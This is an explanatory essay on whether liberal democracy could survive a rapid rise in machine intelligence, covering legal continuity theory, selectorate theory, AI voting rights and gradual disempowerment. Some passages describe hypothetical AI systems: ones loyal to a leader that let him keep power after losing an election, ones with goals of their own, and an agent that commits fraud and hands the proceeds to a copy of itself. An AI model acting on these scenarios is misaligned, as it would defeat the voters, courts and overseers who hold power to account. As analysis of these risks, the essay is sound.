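# Would liberal democratic institutions survive a rapid rise in machine intelligence?

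## What it means for institutions to continue or to break

Liberal democracy is a form of government in which citizens can remove their rulers by vote, law binds those rulers, and the state protects individual rights and property. Its legislatures, courts, parties, civil services and markets took shape when humans did all of a society's thinking. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of that thinking, and people disagree about what would happen to these institutions if it came to do nearly all of it within a few years. Some expect constitutions to absorb the change, as they absorbed industrialisation, while others expect a break as deep as a revolution, though possibly without violence.

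Much of the disagreement in this debate comes from loose use of the words "continue" and "break." A country can lose free government without changing a word of its constitution, and people can go on voting, suing and trading much as before even after their country illegally discards its constitution.

### The parts of a liberal democracy

An institution here means a lasting set of rules and the bodies that apply them, such as a constitution, a court, a market, or an electoral system. Liberal democracy combines several kinds of institutions, and a society can have some without the others. Hong Kong under British rule had independent courts and secure property, but a governor sent from London ran the territory, and residents could not vote him out. Elected governments elsewhere have jailed their critics and seized their businesses.

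The parts also depend on each other. A vote achieves little if the government can jail the opposition before polling day, so elections need laws that bind the government. Those laws in turn depend on elections, because a ruler whom nobody can remove can easily replace the judges. Property matters for politics too, because people who can earn a living, rent a hall or print a newspaper without official permission can organise against the people in office.

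### Legal continuity

A country has legal continuity when it makes each new rule in the way its earlier rules allowed. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen gave this idea its classic form. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, he uses the example of a hanging, which is a punishment and not a murder because a court ordered it, a criminal statute authorised the court, a legislature passed the statute, and the constitution gave the legislature its power. The makers of that constitution may have followed the amendment procedure of an older one. The chain ends at a first constitution that nobody had legal authority to make. Lawyers can only presuppose that people ought to obey it, and Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm.

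On this theory, a revolution is any change of constitution made "in a manner not prescribed by the constitution valid until then". An army, a crowd or the government itself can carry one out, with or without violence. A self-coup, in which someone who lawfully holds office unlawfully seizes further power, therefore also counts. The change is still a revolution if most ordinary law stays the same. Judges usually go on applying the old statutes on debt and theft, but Kelsen held that those statutes now bind because the new constitution has adopted them, much as German law once adopted Roman law.

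Kelsen's test does not depend on what the rules contain. South Africa's apartheid parliament enacted the interim constitution that ended its own rule and led to democracy. Germany's parliament led the country out of democracy in 1933 by voting to let the cabinet make laws without it. The chain of legal authority remained unbroken in South Africa and arguably in Germany too.

A legal order does depend partly on obedience. Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), imagines a group that overthrows a monarchy by force and proclaims a republic. If people by and large obey the new order, lawyers must treat it as valid, and the monarchy's constitution is no longer in force, although nobody repealed it. If people do not obey, the group's acts are treason under the monarchy's law. Obedience alone does not make a rule valid, since somebody must also have made the rule in the authorised way.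 But an order that officials have stopped applying and people have stopped obeying is no longer law, and even a single statute can lapse through long disuse. A state that firms and citizens ignored could therefore lose its legal order without anyone announcing a revolution.

The basic norm is an odd thing to rest a state on, since nobody can observe it. Critics also argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, that real legal systems are almost never as unified, or as separate from one another, as Kelsen assumed. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart looked for the foundation in what officials do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* sets out the three kinds of rule that Hart thought a developed legal system needs on top of its ordinary commands: a rule of change for making and repealing laws, a rule of adjudication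 for deciding when someone has broken one, and a rule of recognition, which picks out the features that mark a rule as part of the law. Kramer's *In Defense of Hart* explains that officials use the rule of recognition to identify which norms belong to their system. A rough British version is that whatever the Crown enacts in Parliament is law. The rule of recognition exists because officials accept it, not because a further law makes it valid. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, makes this point using the United States Constitution. On Hart's account, then, a break would appear in the conduct of judges, civil servants and police, who would begin to identify law by a different standard.

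Officials may not all switch to a new legal order at the same time. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister of Rhodesia, a British colony under white minority rule, declared independence and announced a new constitution, under which British statutes would apply only if the Rhodesian Parliament extended them. The British Parliament passed an Act reasserting its control. *The Aspirational View on the Problem of Legal Systems' Continuity* (Urashima, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the choice facing judges who had taken office under the old order and stayed on. They could recognise the new government completely, in part, or not at all. Each side had its own highest legislature and highest court, so neither side's rules could settle which legal order was valid without assuming the answer.

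The legal philosopher John Finnis developed the essay "Revolutions and Continuity of Law" (1971) from his study of the Rhodesian litigation and the aftermath of coups and revolutions in Pakistan, Uganda, Cyprus and Ghana. Courts that had survived a coup were citing Kelsen on what a revolution does to the law. In *Philosophy of Law*, Finnis (2011) calls this incoherent, because a theory meant to be free of values cannot guide a judge on where duty lies. The essay explains that "legal system" can mean either a set of rules or the society that has those rules, with all its members and institutions, including those who defy or ignore the law. The rules last partly because the society lasts, and the society stays distinct partly because its members keep treating certain rules as their own. In Rhodesia, the underlying dispute was whether there was one country or two, which no reading of the rules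 alone could have decided.

Finnis also asks why anyone should let a decision made decades ago govern them today, and he answers by appealing to human needs. People who obeyed a rule when it burdened them can fairly expect the same of those it burdens now. Investors need some assurance that the rules will hold, and everyone needs a clear way of changing them when circumstances change. If that is right, legal continuity is valuable because it meets these needs, and an unbroken chain of enactments that no longer met any of them would have lost most of its point.

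*Kelsen and Raz on the Continuity of Legal Systems* (Spagnolo 2013) compares Kelsen's test of authorised change with that of Joseph Raz, who tied the continuity of a legal system to the continuity of its society, and applies both to Australia between 1788 and 2001. Spagnolo also records a sceptical position, on which particular laws and institutions last or fail to last, but the continuity of the whole is only a matter of degree, with no deeper fact to find. That position is hard to refute, and we lose little by accepting it, because we can still ask which laws and institutions lasted, and for whom.

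### Functional continuity

Functional continuity means that institutions still do what they did for citizens, whether or not the legal text has changed. It requires, for example, that voters can still remove a government, that the government obeys when it loses in court, and that a person whom officials dislike can keep their house and publish an opinion.

Urashima tries to build something like this into the definition of a legal system. The thesis starts from a challenge by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that some questions of identity are empty. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, one could ask whether it survived as one of the two new parties or ceased to exist, but someone who knew everything the members did would have nothing left to learn. The challenge is to explain why a legal system after a coup should be any different. Urashima replies that a person who receives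 an official order has a real question, which is why it should count as law for them. Rulers can answer it only if they give citizens rules to act on and remain accountable under those rules. A legal system therefore stays the same to the extent that it realises the rule of law.

This goes further than most lawyers would, since it makes the survival of a legal system depend partly on its quality. It seems clearer to consider the two kinds of continuity separately, but Urashima's main example shows why the legal question alone is not enough. Brazil almost always had a constitution under military rule from 1964 to 1985, but citizens could not rely on it. The soldiers governed through "Institutional Acts", which no higher rule authorised. The first Act left the democratic constitution of 1946 formally in force but let the president change it at will. The fourth called on Congress to write a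 new constitution, and the resulting text of 1967 ratified the earlier Acts. The fifth, which had no end date, left the 1967 constitution in place but allowed the government to send Congress into recess and to suspend citizens' political rights and habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

Either kind of continuity can exist without the other.

| | Citizens keep what institutions did for them | Citizens lose it |
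|---|---|---|
| **Legal continuity** | Australia, 1901: an Act of the British Parliament joined six self-governing colonies in a federation, and voters could remove governments before and after | Germany, 1933: parliament passed the Enabling Act, and the cabinet could then legislate alone |
| **Legal break** | United States, 1787–89: the new Constitution took effect with nine states' consent, although the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen; elections and courts went on | Brazil, 1964: the military took power and ruled by Acts that no existing law authorised |

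The entries in the grid are approximate. Historians and lawyers still argue over whether the German vote of 1933 was lawful, given the arrests and threats around it. Large parts of the population in the United States and Australia could not vote, so "kept" there means only that those who had the vote kept it. Rome under Augustus, which still had its senate and consuls, would belong beside Germany if the Republic counted as a free government.

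Functional continuity is much harder to observe than legal continuity. Lawyers can often date a legal break to the day, but institutions may lose their function over decades, and the courts may lose it long before elections do, or the other way round. A lack of change is also weak evidence of continuity, because a party may govern for thirty years either because voters like it or because they could not remove it. Distinguishing these cases requires examining de facto power, which rests on force, wealth or organisation rather than law, and asking who would prevail if voters and rulers were in conflict.

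### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary in the level of performance they require. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

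The argument for expecting fast change compares the growth of human and AI research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of the world's total research effort at under 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together these give growth of more than tenfold a year, and improvements made after the main training run raise it above thirtyfold. AI's contribution to research is small at first, so its growth barely affects the total. Once it rivals the human contribution, the total begins to grow at roughly AI's rate. They conclude that a century's worth of technical progress could arrive in under ten years. They expect the speed-up to be greatest in mathematics and computer science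 and weakest where experiments are slow or expensive. The inputs are estimates from 2025 or earlier, and the factor for improvements after the main training run rests on an informal figure from the AI company Anthropic.

This is a problem for institutions because people and procedures would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the last century's technical change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their example is the American drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least fifteen days ahead and met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times faster, a parliament elected for four years would face forty years' worth of new technology before the next election.

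In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) draws the opposite lesson from history, arguing that printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons all looked like ruptures but that societies brought each under new norms and institutions. Societies did adapt, but by the paper's own account adjusting to printing took decades, and an intelligence explosion would leave far less time. Under Makrehchi's proposed test, which allows for this difference, continuity prevails if law, schools and labour markets adapt within years, but not if change overwhelms them within months.

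### Where AI stands in late 2026

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress that it can attribute to AI. Both findings could hold if Claude is leading work that people would otherwise have done at a similar pace, if slower steps elsewhere are holding up overall progress, or if the speed-up is smaller than twofold. So the loop that defines an intelligence explosion has begun to form in at least one company, but it has not yet produced a clear doubling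 of pace.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by about two decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records, in both cases assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, later than the mid-2030 forecast from February 2025 that MacAskill and Moorhouse had cited. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since the institute's experts were judging a system that beats the 90th-percentile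 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it also reflects real disagreement. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to lean earlier than 2050, though hardly a reason to adopt Clark's date.

### Five views of what would follow

One view is that liberal institutions would adapt to such a rapid rise in machine intelligence and survive it, keeping both their legal form and their use to citizens. A more pessimistic view is that elections and courts would survive but citizens would still lose their leverage, because a state that no longer needed their work could disregard them. Other writers worry most about who would control superintelligence, because that person or group would have so much de facto power that no court, army or rival could check them. Others expect governments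 to fall behind and lose authority to companies or other bodies able to act in time. This is close to Kelsen's case of a legal order that fails because people stop following it. Some reject continuity as the aim and would rather design new institutions for the new conditions, even if that meant a legal break.

These views differ first on factual questions about whether democracy can survive once rulers no longer need citizens as workers and soldiers, and whether law, competition between companies, or the AI systems themselves could restrain the people who hold powerful AI. Past regime changes offer some evidence on how often power has shifted while institutions kept their outward form, and on what citizens kept when those institutions disappeared. The remaining disagreement is about how much to value preserving existing institutions through such a change, when a better design might be possible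 and a worse one might become impossible to undo.

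## The view that liberal institutions can adapt and last

The fullest recent case for continuity is *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run a society with advanced AI, even one that has spread to other planets. They expect liberal institutions to need updating, perhaps radically, but want to adapt them rather than replace them.

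Economists, political scientists and philosophers have standard arguments for why markets and democracy work, and each argument holds only under certain conditions. Goldstein and Salib take the arguments one at a time and ask whether advanced AI, explosive growth or space settlement would remove those conditions. They conclude that most of the arguments still hold and that several become stronger.

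Most of these arguments concern whether liberal institutions would still be worth having. That doesn't settle whether they would last, since people can lose an institution even when they need it most. The arguments about incentives do bear on survival, because they explain why rulers and owners would have an interest in keeping the institutions.

### Marx's failed prediction

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who also lived at the start of a radical change and saw real dangers in it. Wages were under pressure, and capital and power were concentrating in few hands. Marx expected these trends to continue, predicted a crisis and called for a post-capitalist society. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and by Goldstein and Salib's account inequality is lower and political power more widely spread. They think Marx went wrong because he projected the harmful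 trends without working out how people would respond. Property rights and freedom of contract brought growth, and voters used the state to build welfare systems. Nobody in Marx's day could have foreseen that coal mining would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician.

This is a fair warning against extrapolating a trend, but it is weaker evidence that institutions will hold. Most adults in Marx's Britain could not vote, so workers had to win some of the institutions that later protected them. That took generations, during which workers could strike because employers needed them. Liberal institutions also collapsed in some industrial countries, including Germany. A success that took a century is weak evidence of how institutions would handle a change that might take a decade and leave employers with no need for workers.

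### Markets

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended markets by arguing that no single person knows what everyone in an economy wants and can do. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it even though few of them know why. Soviet planners had no good substitute for market prices, and their economy stagnated.

Capable AI might succeed where those planners failed, but Goldstein and Salib reply that gathering information is a different task from processing it. Computers have made the processing much easier, but much of the information an economy depends on is tacit. For example, people often cannot say how much a shorter commute is worth to them until they have to choose between two flats. Hayek later argued that this information does not even exist before the choice. Neither version seems entirely convincing, because an AI system that had observed someone for years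 might predict which flat they would take, and a forecast can be accurate about a choice that nobody has made yet.

Their second argument holds however much the planner knows. According to two theorems of welfare economics, a competitive market under ideal conditions reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and it can reach any such outcome if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Under those conditions, even a perfectly informed and benevolent AI planner could improve on the market only by costing less to run. Goldstein and Salib add that nobody should make policy on the assumption that such a planner will exist.

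Real markets fall short of the ideal conditions, and AI might widen the gap, for example by creating monopolies. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them. Goldstein and Salib answer that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners sell to people with better uses for an asset, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. But a break-up requires a government stronger than the company, and substitutes could come too late if the leading company used its own AI to stay ahead.

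Markets also fail when a deal affects people outside it, an effect economists call an externality. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make these effects easier to measure and therefore to tax, as some governments tax carbon. They also argue that most harms are local, like those from a car crash, while a scientific discovery can benefit everyone. But the harms from carbon dioxide and infectious diseases spread widely, and a cheap method of making a dangerous virus would be an especially severe externality.

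Proponents of this view argue that companies with better products take customers from companies that stagnate, and they see no reason for AI to end this. New ideas might eventually run out, but markets would still allocate goods. Even with abundance, people would have to choose between goods, and a growing population would limit how much each person could have.

AI could improve markets by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. Under the Coase theorem, if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade their way to an efficient outcome regardless of who owned what at the start. That outcome could still leave most people with almost nothing. As trade gets easier, more of the remaining dispute is about initial ownership, which Goldstein and Salib leave to taxes and transfers. They regard inequality as a comparatively boring problem with a known solution, according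 to Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast interview about the paper. That solution works as long as voters control the government that collects the taxes.

### Democracy

Goldstein and Salib expect the knowledge-based argument for democracy to weaken. That argument goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, a majority of 101 such voters will be right about 98% of the time. If new technology makes individual predictions very accurate, voting adds little accuracy. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently. If all 101 follow the advice of the same AI system, their majority is as reliable as that system.

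Elections let a country correct its mistakes even when voters know little. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they could not have recognised the best policy in advance. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance. Democracies can also change their own rules, through legislation, constitutional amendments or new voting systems. Goldstein and Salib think a rapid rise in machine intelligence strengthens this argument, because governments will be more uncertain about which policies will work, and without elections a bad policy could last much longer, for instance under a dictator with a greatly extended life.

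They are probably right that correcting errors will matter more, but that does not make it easier. Voters can correct errors only at elections, and some errors, such as handing a country's armed forces to an unsafe AI system, might be impossible to undo by the time of the next one.

Liberal democracy also allows people with different values to live together. Legislatures produce compromises, and rights protect minorities from the majority. Goldstein and Salib expect this to become more important, since a future society might include enhanced humans and many kinds of AI whose aims differ more than human aims do. They also hope that public debate will improve moral views, because groups that shut out unwelcome arguments would lose ground to more open ones. Their case depends little on that hope, since they think markets serve people well even when the traders are selfish. Another argument is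 that democracy lets the rich commit to redistribution that they could otherwise withdraw once the threat of revolt had passed. The strength of this argument depends on whether citizens could still revolt.

### Selectorate theory

Goldstein and Salib's most important argument about incentives comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of that group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. A democracy has a large selectorate and, under majority rule, a coalition of just over half of it. In a monarchy, both groups may consist of nobles. An autocracy often has a large selectorate and a small coalition, so millions of people may vote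 while a few generals and party officials decide who rules.

Leaders can spend money on private goods, which only their supporters enjoy, or on public goods such as roads and research, which benefit everyone. For example, in a country with a million citizens, all of whom can vote, and a budget of 1 billion, the leader can divide the money among supporters or spend it all on a public good worth 3,000 to each citizen.

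| | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 500,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's share of the budget | 1,000,000 | about 2,000 |
| Value of the public good to each supporter | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The better offer to supporters | The money | The public good |

The public good is worth 3 billion to the country in both cases, three times what it costs, but only the leader with the larger coalition has a reason to provide it. Providing it becomes the leader's better option once the coalition exceeds about 333,000 people, which is the budget divided by 3,000. Wanting to stay in office is enough to motivate this choice, even for a leader who is neither kind nor wise.

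Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would stop working. Budgets and electorates may grow, but leaders would still have to win over a majority. They use the same reasoning against the fear that a few owners of AI would dominate everyone else. Suppose one private company owned all the AI systems that do the country's work. A party could win votes by promising to tax the company heavily, or take it over, and share out the proceeds. Growth might suffer, but the owners would be a tiny minority of voters, so the policy would be popular and would last.

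### Whether a ruler would still need votes

All of this assumes the size of the coalition. In the example, election law makes 500,001 people enough to choose the government. But a leader who loses the vote leaves office because soldiers, police and civil servants would stop obeying him if he stayed. Their obedience to the law gives voters de facto power. If AI systems personally loyal to the leader could do these people's work, he could lose the election and remain in office without first changing the election law. His real winning coalition would then be the people who control the AI systems, perhaps a few hundred of them, and he would do better to pay them than to build roads.

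In their interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib take seriously the danger that loyal AI bureaucrats and armies could make autocracy more competitive by removing the need for a human coalition. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, goes further. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI, and asks whether someone with a vast AI workforce could go around them.

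The paper answers that AI systems may have goals of their own, so a leader would have to bargain with them much as leaders now do with human followers. This protects citizens only if the systems do not reliably obey, but developers are trying to make them follow instructions. Even if a leader had to bargain with his AI systems, he might satisfy them without giving human voters anything.

The example of the single company has the same weakness. A popular law against the company achieves nothing unless officials can enforce it, and a company that owned all the AI labour might be better equipped than the state. Goldstein and Salib say that democratic politics could look very different depending on whether a government owns one dominant AGI, a handful of companies compete, most people can own a good model, or AI agents own themselves. Selectorate theory is most reassuring when ownership is widely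 spread and the army still needs many people's cooperation, and offers little reassurance if one government owns the only AGI.

### Shared law and shared values

Long before today's AI systems existed, the economist Robin Hanson argued that sharing a law with AIs matters more than giving them the right values, which is the aim of much AI safety work. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place that needed their skills, had good things to buy at low prices, and kept theft and violence in check, rather than choose from a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge AI systems of roughly human ability in the same way, as possible trading partners who need to be capable and law-abiding.

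He compares humans living alongside far more capable AI systems to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. In a very rich economy, even modest savings could buy a comfortable life.

For this to work, AIs should use the same law among themselves as with humans, so that they cannot easily discard human property rights without disturbing their own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson recommends that humans and AIs live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that institutions treat them with as few formal differences as possible. He does not claim that there is nothing to fear, since most horses could not earn enough to cover their keep once cars replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own things, which is why he puts so much weight on savings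 and secure property.

Law also has a practical advantage, because a court can establish whether a company dumped waste in a river much more easily than whether the company cares about the river. Likewise, if nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, it will likely be much easier to establish what the system did than what it cares about.

The harder question is why the stronger party would keep to a single law for both groups. European settlers in Australia and North America upheld contracts and land titles among themselves while taking land from the people already living there, without weakening their own property law. Pensioners today are also protected by younger voters who expect to grow old, but AI systems would not have this reason to protect humans because they will not become human. Hanson acknowledges part of the problem when he says that large numbers of newcomers could vote to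 overturn the law under which the existing population prospers, or revolt if they were very unhappy.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Goldstein and Salib propose giving AI systems a reason of their own to uphold the law. If an AI system carries out its owner's wishes, the state can influence its behaviour by threatening to punish the owner. That threat may have no effect on a system that pursues its own goals. They argue that systems of this kind should have legal rights and duties, as they had in an earlier paper, which Forethought's *AI Rights for Human Safety* discusses. An AI that cannot own property has no money to lose to a fine and cannot keep a payment, so neither gives it a reason to obey the law. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would have a stake in the legal order and a lawful way to pursue its goals.

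The law would then have to decide what counts as one AI, catch the ones that break the rules, settle their disputes and protect them from abuse. The first task may be the hardest. If an agent commits fraud, passes the money to a copy of itself and shuts down, a court would have to decide whether the copy owes the debt. Goldstein and Salib regard such problems as matters of implementation that would not change how markets basically work. That seems plausible for trade, since companies already have legal personality and can split, merge and dissolve.

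### AI voters who can be copied

Copying is a much bigger problem for elections. An AI voter would be faster and cheaper to create than a human one, and its maker could adjust its preferences, whereas parents have little control over how their children will vote. If every AI had a vote, AIs could soon outnumber people, and whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy the election. In the country of a million voters, one person with 1,000,001 obedient copies would hold a majority. Every citizen would still have a vote, but the winning coalition would be just one person, so the leader would no longer have the same reason to provide public goods.

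Goldstein and Salib treat this as a new form of an old problem, the tyranny of the majority. The United States Constitution deals with that problem partly through the Senate, where every state has equal weight whatever its population, and partly through the Bill of Rights, which puts some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. They suggest several rules in the same spirit:

- deny the vote to AI systems that act for a particular person, since they would only duplicate that person's vote
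- limit the total share of votes that AIs can hold
- restrict how many new AIs anyone may create
- require random variation in the political outlook of new AIs, or build basic liberal values into them.

A limit on AIs' total share of the vote looks the most practical, because officials could apply it without finding out any AI system's real goals, though they would still need to agree on the share. Denying the vote to AIs that act for someone else requires a test of independence, and owners would have an incentive to train their systems to pass it. Building values into AI systems is an awkward remedy for liberals, because a government that decides what its voters will believe is partly choosing its own electorate.

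Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to be in constitutions so that an ordinary majority could not remove them. They expect all sides to prefer such rules because manufacturing voters would be costly, nobody could be sure of winning, and the contest could destroy the democracy that everyone benefits from. This reasoning is strongest before any AI can vote, while nobody knows who would win. They say the best rule also depends on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally. Forethought reports that, despite the difficulties, Goldstein and Salib would rather extend the vote to AIs that have their own values than hand decisions over to a superintelligence.

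### Open global investment

Institutions might also last because the people who build AGI keep using them. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more ordinary corporations should develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would write the safety rules and could block dangerous products. It would also promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company could spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not put it forward with a very high level of conviction.

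He builds on property and company law mainly because they are already well established, while a new international body would take years to set up and would be untested. Wide ownership should also protect the arrangement, since influential people in many countries would lose money if a government broke it. A rival state might race a little less hard if it owned part of the leading company.

Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than nationalisation, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. A nationalised project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while he roughly estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both figures indicate extreme inequality,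 and owning shares does not guarantee much control. In one of his examples, a special class of share carries 1,000 votes, so 1,001 such shares would outvote a million ordinary ones. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but existing company law does not require it.

Goldstein and Salib reassure voters that a democracy could take over an AI company that became too powerful, but Bostrom wants to make expropriation as difficult and costly as the law allows. Secure property encourages investment and gives foreigners a reason to trust the arrangement, but it also removes one way for citizens to regain control. Anyone who argues that liberal institutions can last has to decide how much security of property and how much public control to give up. Ordinary taxes on profits, which Bostrom's model permits, are probably the best compromise.

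Bostrom accepts that if AI advances very quickly, regulation alone will not keep up, and much would then depend on the judgement of particular executives and officials. He suggests regular meetings between the AI company and a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company. He intends his governance model only for the period before full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes. Legal continuity could survive such an arrangement quite easily, but functional continuity is more doubtful because voters and courts would find it hard to challenge decisions that a few people made quickly and in private.

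### Whether change will be slow enough

Liberal institutions could adapt much more easily if AI took decades to change society. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations come to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Even if invention became extremely fast, they argue, companies would still have to reorganise their work, and governments would still have to revise their laws.

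Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

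Caution slows the spread of AI further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. A tool for predicting sepsis gave hospitals reason for caution. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

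The survey is now two years old. The essay's prediction depends on AI remaining a tool that people control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and do not try to describe what would happen if it arrived. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, thinks that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as a normal technology.

The argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy is persuasive on unemployment, education and liability, because legislatures would have time to deal with them. It is less reassuring about power, because a government could automate its security forces while most offices still worked much as they do today. An AI company can also use its own systems in research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Goldstein and Salib's argument holds only if the government still depends on its voters, and a few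 early users of AI might end that dependence long before the technology had spread widely.

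## The view that elections and courts survive but citizens lose their leverage

Some writers expect governments to stop depending on their voters while elections and every other institution remain in place. Parties would still campaign, courts would still sit and the constitution would stay the same, but citizens could no longer make the government do anything it did not already want to do. The usual explanation is that citizens have influence because rulers and employers need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could end this need.

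### Democracy as a product of industrial conditions

States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all were dictatorships. A few Greek cities came close to democracy, but only for a couple of centuries. Democracy's recent spread is weak evidence that it will endure, because many other social trends have reversed after two centuries. A better forecast needs an explanation of why democracy spread when it did.

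The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy because voters may take their wealth, and give way when they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from a revolt. In their account, industrialisation made elites fear voters less and revolt more. A government can divide an estate among farmworkers without losing much of the harvest, but it cannot easily divide a car factory, and the manufacturer can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from having educated workers, so taxes for schools were partly in their own interest. Meanwhile, workers moved into cities, where they could organise more easily, and governments needed them for mass armies.

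Widespread automation could undo most of this. Owners would gain little from educating people they did not employ, and strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force. Owners would also have more to lose from democracy, because voters without wages would have strong reason to demand large transfers. The theory leaves out culture and does not explain every case, so it justifies worry more than a confident prediction. It also mainly explains why elites gave people the vote, and taking the vote back could be much harder than granting it.

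### An economy that needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they start to fail if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. The scenario only requires companies and officials to keep choosing AI wherever it does the job better or more cheaply. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI system that plots against its owners.

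In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them get by doing work that companies need. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and a more severe one in which AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

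*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) reports that labour's share of American income fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58%, although the labour share has been called remarkably stable. American voters could still remove governments afterwards, but a fall of six points is a poor guide to what would happen if the share fell close to zero.

### Whether human wages would hold up

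People might keep earning good wages even if AI could do every job better. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because time the better one spends on one task is time lost from another. Suppose an hour of computing power can produce research worth $1,000 or do an hour of care work. A care home would have to pay $1,000 for that hour, so it would rather hire a person at any wage below that.

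The principle guarantees that people will have something to trade, but not that they will earn enough from it to live on. If companies built so much computing power that an extra hour of it was worth only $2, no care home would need to pay a person more than $2 for work that hour could do.

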